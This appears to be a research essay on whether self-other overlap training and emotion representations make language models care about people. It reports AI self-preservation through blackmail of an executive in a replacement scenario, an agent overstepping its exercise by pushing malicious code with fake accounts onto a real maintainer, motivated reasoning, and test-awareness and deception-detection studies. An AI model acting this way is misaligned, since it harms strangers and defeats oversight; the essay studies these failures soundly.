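The burglar results have a simple explanation that doesn't require the model to care about Bob. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that today's language models mostly produce what a person would write in similar circumstances. Nobody planning a theft would direct themselves to the wrong room. So if training makes a model process "recommend a room to Bob" more like "recommend a room to yourself", it would naturally name the right room.

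The sample answers from Mistral fit this explanation. Before training, it recommended the bedroom and said it was deliberately misleading Bob. Afterwards it recommended the dining room and added, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." That sounds like advice to a fellow thief, or to oneself. It mentions nothing about Bob's interests or about honesty. (Written explanations can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer, and the researchers told the two larger models to give only the name of a room.)

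A model that answers Bob as it would answer itself hasn't weighed the espresso machine against Bob's welfare. Its honest answer therefore isn't a sacrifice for Bob's sake, though it looks like one because the model gives up the machine.

Honesty towards Bob is also a strange test of care, since he is a burglar. Someone who cared about the owner of the house would have a good reason to lie to Bob, as the homeowner does in Hagendorff's version. A model that always told the truth would be valuable for other reasons, but it could give the opposite answer to a model that acted out of concern for others.

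### An agent that acts as if nobody is there

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on simulated agents that learn from reward. A blue agent and a red agent move around a space with two landmarks, a goal and a fake. Only blue has the information about which is which, so red follows blue. In the deceptive version, blue earns a reward when red is near the fake landmark, and learns to lead red there before going to the goal. In the honest version, blue has no such incentive and heads straight for the goal.

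The researchers then continued training the deceptive agent with an added SOO loss, while still rewarding it for deception. The agent ended up moving much like the honest one.

This looks like a stronger result than the burglar test, because blue behaved honestly despite a reward for deceiving. But the "self" activations come from a moment when red is too far away for blue to detect, and for the "other" activations the researchers edit the same scene to put red within range. Reducing the difference therefore trains blue to process the scene the same way whether or not red is within range. (Another term in the loss discourages blue from changing its movements too much.) An agent that ignores red can't lead it into a trap, and will go to the goal.

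That is safer for red, but if anything, blue has become more indifferent to it. If blue cared about red and slowed down whenever red fell behind, it would need to track where red was, so its activations would differ depending on whether red was nearby. By this measure, a caring agent would have less overlap than an indifferent one.

The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. Before any SOO training, the researchers could use average overlap to distinguish honest agents from deceptive ones with 94 percent accuracy over 100 to 500 episodes, and perfectly over more. They hope such a measure could help catch deceptive systems because it is hard to fake. But only the deceptive agents had a reason to react to red, so the measure may have detected which agents were paying attention to red. A helpful agent that also paid attention to red could then be mistaken for a deceptive one.

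Measures of deception often detect something else that happens to accompany it. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned AI, describes tests of programs that look for deception in a language model's activations. The programs often gave false positives on harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm, answers in the voice of a medieval peasant, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line.

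### The sandwich objection

In an online discussion of SOO fine-tuning, one commenter worried that if the method were pushed too far, a household robot asked to make someone a sandwich might make itself one instead, because it would represent that person exactly as it represents itself. Another commenter thought this problem was serious enough to defeat the whole proposal.

The objection works because care requires distinguishing the other person from oneself. To help someone, a system has to act on what that person needs, which may be quite different from what the system would want in their place. The burglar test can't detect a failure to do this, because Bob and the model want the same thing.

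A better test would give the model and Bob different needs. Suppose the model reads a story in which it loves peanut butter and Bob is allergic to peanuts. The kitchen has plenty of peanut butter sandwiches and the study has plenty of cheese sandwiches, so the model has no reason to keep Bob away from either. Bob is hungry and doesn't know which sandwiches are where, and the model is asked which room he should go to.

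| What Bob asks | A model that cares about Bob | A model that answers as it would for itself | A model that always names the room with the most valuable item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the espresso machine? | The true room | The true room | The true room |
| Where is the plastic fork? | The true room | The true room | The wrong room |
| Where should I go for lunch? | The study | The kitchen | Unclear |

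Only the question about lunch distinguishes care from answering as if for oneself. A model without SOO fine-tuning would almost certainly send Bob to the study, so if the training changed that answer, it would have made the model worse.

Defenders of the method can reply that it aims for partial overlap, which should leave enough of the difference between Bob and the model intact. To see how far this helps, suppose that the model wants to choose well for Bob but estimates his preferences like this:

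estimated value for Bob = (1 − s) × real value for Bob + s × value for the model

Here s is the degree of overlap, from 0 to 1. Suppose the peanut butter sandwich is worth −10 to Bob and 5 to the model, and the cheese sandwich is worth 2 to both. The model's estimate for peanut butter is then 15s − 10, which is higher than the 2 for cheese only if s is above 0.8. So even a model with a lot of overlap would choose cheese and keep Bob safe, as long as s is below 0.8.

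Now suppose Bob isn't allergic to peanut butter but likes it less than cheese, so it is worth 1 to him. The estimate becomes 1 + 4s, and the model gives him the wrong sandwich once s is above 0.25. Partial overlap would protect people from disasters but override their milder preferences, and a safety test could easily miss this kind of error.

In this example, the model already aimed to choose well for Bob, and overlap only made it worse at doing so.

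Even if chatbots have no tastes to impose on anyone, since they don't eat, AI systems do have permissions and information that their users lack. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read all of its customers' files, and one customer asks to see another's. If the agent treated that request as it would its own, it would hand over the file. This would betray the other customer, even though the agent had been perfectly honest.

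The objection matters most for the next step Carauleanu and colleagues propose. They suggest treating the assistant and user labels in a conversation as "self" and "other", and increasing the overlap between how a model processes its own preferences and how it processes the user's. They accept that this will need careful balancing, and expect larger experiments with language models to include a term that protects useful distinctions, as their experiment with the blue agent did.

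*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on Buddhist ideas to propose an AI that sees no fundamental line between its own welfare and that of people or ecosystems, but it says the AI must still be able to tell its own body and actions from those of others. An earlier experiment with a dialogue system gives a practical reason to keep that distinction. In *Don't Lose Yourself! Empathetic Response Generation via Explicit Self-Other Awareness* (2022), merging the parts of the system that represented its own state and the other speaker's made its replies worse. Relying only on the part about itself made them much worse still.

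### Bob's beliefs and Bob's interests

Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether their models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. In a scenario called Perspectives, the model and its friend Bob are on a game show. Each finds a gold watch, for example, but in different rooms, and the host asks the model where Bob thinks the watch is. After SOO fine-tuning, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys 95.2 percent of the time.

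This rules out the crudest version of the sandwich objection, in which the model can no longer distinguish itself from anyone else. But the test is very easy, because the story puts Bob in only one of the rooms and mentions that he talked about what he saw there. A model can answer by matching his name to a room.

The test is also about what Bob believes, while the sandwich objection is about what he needs and whose needs guide the model. A model could know where Bob thinks the watch is and still choose his lunch by its own tastes. It could even use its knowledge of his beliefs to rob him. Byrnes points out that hunters and soldiers think about the minds of those they are about to kill.

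The good scores on Perspectives also weaken the claim that SOO fine-tuning makes a model represent itself and others alike. If the models still kept Bob's view separate from their own, the training may have changed little beyond how they answer questions about recommending rooms. CalmeRys, the model whose MLP layers showed the largest increase in overlap, was also the only one to lose accuracy on Perspectives. With three models this could easily be chance, but we would expect it if more overlap makes it harder to keep different people's views separate.

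Tests where the model can give something up would be more informative about care. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one where a model divides money with another player. The model gave away 46.4 percent on average with no special instructions, and 22.1 percent when told to play a selfish character. Researchers could test whether SOO fine-tuning makes the selfish character more generous.

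An equal split would be hard to interpret, however, because a model that did not distinguish the two players would also have no reason to favour either. The researchers would need to make the money worth far more to the other player, so that a model that cared would give most of it away, while one that assumed the other player was just like itself would still split it evenly. Because the money is imaginary, giving it away would still be weaker evidence of care than a person's decision to endure shocks.

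### The appeal to altruists and psychopaths

Carauleanu and colleagues justify their method partly with research on people. They note that extraordinary altruists show more overlap between self and other in the anterior insula, that altruists lie less when a lie would hurt someone, and that people with psychopathic traits show less overlap for pain and deceive more. They conclude that overlap may influence honesty as well as empathy.

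They put this cautiously, and it was a reasonable source of ideas, but it is weak evidence that the method will make AI systems care. The scans of kidney donors can't show whether overlap leads to altruism or results from it. The paper cites two studies on psychopathy. One, led by Kathryn Berluti, found that activity patterns for felt and observed pain were less similar in psychopathy. The other, Decety's 2013 study of prisoners, didn't test whether the men represented their own pain and someone else's alike, and other scans of offenders conflict with it.

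Lying isn't very specific to psychopathy either. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) compared people's scores for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy with how often they lied in an experiment, and found that lying was most strongly associated with narcissism. Among language models trained to show each trait, the narcissistic ones also lied the most. A theory that traces deception to a lack of shared pain doesn't obviously predict this.

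Even if overlap makes people kinder, these language models have a different kind of overlap. In kidney donors, the overlap is between their own pain and a stranger's, and pain already has a negative value for them. The SOO training prompts are about stealing things and suggesting rooms, not pain, and nothing in the training makes Bob's suffering bad for the model. Empathic DQN at least scored the other's position with values that the robot had learned for itself. SOO fine-tuning has no such step, which Carauleanu and colleagues see as an advantage because it needs less hand-coding.

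### Whether the effect would last

One argument for SOO fine-tuning is that it changes how a model represents people, rather than rewarding it for good-looking answers. A scheming model could learn to give such answers while keeping its real aims, but a change in its representations might be harder to fake. Carauleanu and colleagues hope that reducing the distinction between self and other during safety training would make it harder for a model to maintain a hidden agenda. They haven't tested this, and suggest trying the method on models deliberately trained to conceal their intentions.

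In the online discussion of the sandwich problem, another commenter doubted that the effect would survive in a much more capable system, which would know that it is not the same as other people. Once it could reflect on its goals, it might keep the habits its training had given it or decide to undo them. Someone replied that this objection would apply to every method of aligning an AI that can modify itself. The commenter agreed that the worry is general, and called it one more difficulty rather than proof that alignment is impossible.

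The worry seems worse for SOO fine-tuning than for some other methods. A system that cares about people has a reason to protect that care when it reflects, since losing it would be bad for them. But if a system is honest with Bob because it partly mistakes him for itself, it has no such reason to preserve the overlap. From its point of view the overlap is an error, which it will tend to correct as it gets better at modelling the world.

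Ordinary learning may undo the training without any reflection. Byrnes's argument about tofu implies that such learning will separate self and other wherever the difference affects reward, and developers now give language models a great deal of further training on tasks with rewards. Researchers could conveniently test this on Carauleanu and colleagues' blue agent, which had the SOO loss applied throughout its extra training. They could switch that loss off, keep rewarding the agent for deception, and measure how long it takes to start leading red into the trap again.

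## What ordinary language models do with their models of people

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and knowing what someone believes and feels makes it easier to predict what they will write next. Ordinary models might therefore represent people in detail without anything like SOO fine-tuning. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that language models encode both their own beliefs and other people's. When the researchers altered these representations, the models' performance on mindreading tests changed, which suggests that the models were using them.

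Such tests require a model to keep a character's beliefs separate from its own. In Jones's chocolate story, the boy doesn't know that the girl is watching, so a model that merged his beliefs with its own would get the answer wrong. Emotions are a better place to look for the kind of overlap between self and other that might produce care.

### The same features for every speaker

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector. They stress that these vectors don't imply that the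 model feels anything.

To compare self and other, the researchers used dialogues in which a user and an AI assistant had different, randomly chosen emotions. The model's pattern for the user's fear when the user spoke was very similar to its pattern for the assistant's fear when the assistant spoke, so the same internal features serve both. But the model used a second set of patterns, almost unrelated to the first, for the emotions of whoever was not speaking. Both sets worked the same way when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with two ordinary characters.

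The first set of patterns works rather like the word "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. By the standards of brain scanning, this is a shared code, and a clearer one than researchers have found in the human insula. The model also keeps track of which emotion belongs to whom, which people with mirror-touch synaesthesia sometimes find hard.

It isn't the kind of sharing that Millidge's theory needs, though, because that theory starts from the learner's own pain. A child knows what a trapped finger feels like before understanding much about anyone else's. A language model first learns about fear from text about other people, and only later does its developer train it to play an assistant. If anything spread, it probably spread from other people to the assistant. (Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out that the model also has features reserved for the assistant, which they didn't find.)

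The emotion vectors do affect something like value. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made the model choose that activity more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made the model choose it less often. So these representations do more than help the model predict text. But choosing between imaginary activities requires no sacrifice, so the choices are weak evidence about care.

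### Warmth towards the user

In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking some Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, with the rest of the message unchanged, made the "terrified" vector more active. Since the user still claimed to feel great, the model was responding to the danger to the user, not copying the user's mood. In a person, we would call that concern rather than affect sharing.

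The "loving" vector also became more active just before the model replied to each of eight users in very different moods, including one who complained that its last answer was useless. We would expect this of a model trained to be kind to its users, but it is much less clear that the warmth helps them.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by adding the "loving" vector to the model's activations, which made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. One user believed their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Normally, the model explained how coincidences can mislead people, suggested a way to test the belief, and advised the user to talk to someone about the anxiety. With the vector added, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and encouraged the user to paint more joyful scenes. When the researchers subtracted the vector,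 the model rejected the belief more bluntly than it normally did.

Someone who cared about this user would not want them to keep believing they could foresee floods. The more loving reply sounds kinder but is worse for the user, so warm language is a poor measure of care in a language model, just as sympathetic phrases were a doubtful measure in the study of synaesthetes.

### Kyle's desperation and the assistant's

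Another of the team's experiments bears more directly on the dispute over care and manipulation. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a fictional company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, an executive, is about to restrict its abilities and is having an affair. Kyle has written to a colleague, begging for secrecy because exposure would destroy his marriage.

The "desperate" vector became much more active when the model read Kyle's plea. It was active again when the model reasoned about how little time Alex had left and decided to threaten Kyle with exposure. The model thus used the same vector to represent both the victim's desperation and the blackmailer's.

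The researchers then altered the vectors in a similar story, in which the company plans to replace Alex. Each change was only about a twentieth of the typical size of the model's activations:

| Change to the model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

If sharing another's desperation were enough to produce care, a model with more of the shared feature should have gone easier on Kyle. The blackmail is weak evidence against that idea, because the researchers added the vector throughout the test, so it affected both how the model read Kyle's emails and how it reasoned about Alex. The second effect probably explains most of the blackmail, since the altered model wrote frantically about Alex's survival. A person in a panic may also treat others badly without having lost the ability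 to care about them.

Adding the vector only while the model reads Kyle's emails would be a better test. If blackmail then became rarer, the model's representation of Kyle's distress would be restraining it, whereas if blackmail became more common, the model would be treating his distress as leverage. This would also directly test whether representing a person's feelings more strongly makes a model more manipulative.

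Another limitation of the experiment is that Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

### Similar emotions, different conduct

If representations of emotion determined how a model treats people, models with similar representations should treat people similarly. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared small models from several developers by measuring which of 21 emotions each model represented as similar. The results were similar across the five model families with well-organised representations, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92.

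Two of these models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, have opposite temperaments by Jeong's measure. Qwen backs down more easily than Llama when someone disputes what it has said, but follows procedures less consistently. Their emotion representations still correlated at 0.81. Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour comes from how the models use these representations.

That is plausible, but the similarity may mostly reflect what the words mean. Any system that has learned English should put fear closer to anxiety than to bliss, and Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that even a simple program for comparing words would find much the same structure. Two models could share this structure and still differ in how strongly a particular person's fear affects them. A model could also give way in an argument without caring about the other person.

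### An attack on a real stranger

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked Claude Mythos 5 and other models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

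In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Fake supporters are useful only if the maintainer tends to give way when several people ask for the same thing. Mythos 5 therefore needed some understanding of people to come up with this plan, and it used that understanding to try to manipulate the maintainer.

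Mythos 5 had referred to the maintainer as a "persona", as if this person were part of the exercise. In August, the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If it took the maintainer for a fictional character, the attack would reflect a factual mistake and reveal little about care.

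To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the task in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

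With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue, it still attacked just as often. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run they observed.

Mythos 5's treatment of the maintainer is better evidence about care than anything the model writes to a sad user, because sparing the maintainer meant giving up a way to finish the task. The case is roughly equivalent to Massaccesi's squeezing experiment. Information about the stranger made no difference to what Mythos 5 did.

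When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. Three attacks are still alarming, but the large drop suggests that the prohibition influenced the model far more than the fact that a person would be hurt.

### Excuses

The models may not simply have known about the harm and not cared, because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what it was considering while it worked. In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues found reasoning about real harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may have been able to recognise the harm but never considered it.

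When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served the goal of completing the task.

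An agent might persuade itself that its victim isn't real because it minds hurting people, which is close to Byrnes's point about dehumanisation. It might also do so because it cares only about staying within the rules, since attacking a simulated maintainer might be part of the exercise but attacking a real one couldn't be. The strong effect of the prohibition makes the second explanation more likely.

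### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at its written reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
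| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both got perfect scores, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same priorities might have gone ahead.

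The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Experiments on people have a similar problem, since volunteers also know that researchers are watching them.

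Even without that problem, the last column of the table would not show which models care. It combines "this would hurt someone" with "this isn't allowed", and only the first concerns the maintainer. Researchers could separate them by telling a model, in a simulation, that the rules permit it to attack anyone. This would remove a purely rule-following model's reason to hold back, but a model that cared about the maintainer would still have one.

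### Whether "psychopathic" is the right word

The comparison with psychopathy holds in at least one respect. Like the offenders in Meffert's study, Mythos 5 did better when prompted. It identified the harm when asked about it but often ignored it while working.

But psychopathy is a lasting pattern that assessors look for across a person's life, while these models' behavior changes very easily. Adding one section to a summary stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks, and small changes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations made it go from never blackmailing to blackmailing in most runs. Nobody has found a similarly easy way to change how a callous person behaves.

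The blackmail results also poorly match the usual picture of a cold, unfeeling psychopath, since more desperation made blackmail more common and more calm eliminated it. That picture better fits what happened when Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "nervous" vector. The model again blackmailed Kyle more often, confidently and with few moral reservations. The same model can therefore blackmail someone in a state that resembles panic or in one that resembles fearlessness, and "psychopathic" describes only the second state.

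It is also unclear whether care, or its absence, should be attributed to the model or to the character it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues compare a language model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. Developers train the character to be helpful and honest, but they can't specify what it should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people and fictional characters. It may write the assistant as a cornered AI in a story about one, or as a hacker who treats everything within reach as part of the game in a hacking contest. The character's behavior doesn't necessarily show what the model is like, just as a novelist isn't a murderer because a character kills someone.

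This correction is useful, but it doesn't make the conduct harmless. A fictional character can't poison a real person, whereas Mythos 5 had an internet connection, so its actions could have real effects. The explanation is also too flexible as it stands, because one could attribute a model's kindness to a kind character just as easily as an attack to a ruthless one.

Researchers could test this by giving Mythos 5 an ordinary job, such as getting a fault fixed before a deadline, in which deceiving a maintainer would again help it finish. If it treated the maintainer decently, that would suggest the hacking contest had brought out a ruthless character. If it created fake accounts there too, its behavior would look more like a general disregard for anyone who gets in the way of a task. The institute's experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they all involved cybersecurity challenges.

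Until someone does this, it seems better to describe what the model did than to explain why it did it. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). That description is accurate whether the cause was a role, a habit of finishing tasks by any means or something else, although it leaves out the indifference to the person being deceived.
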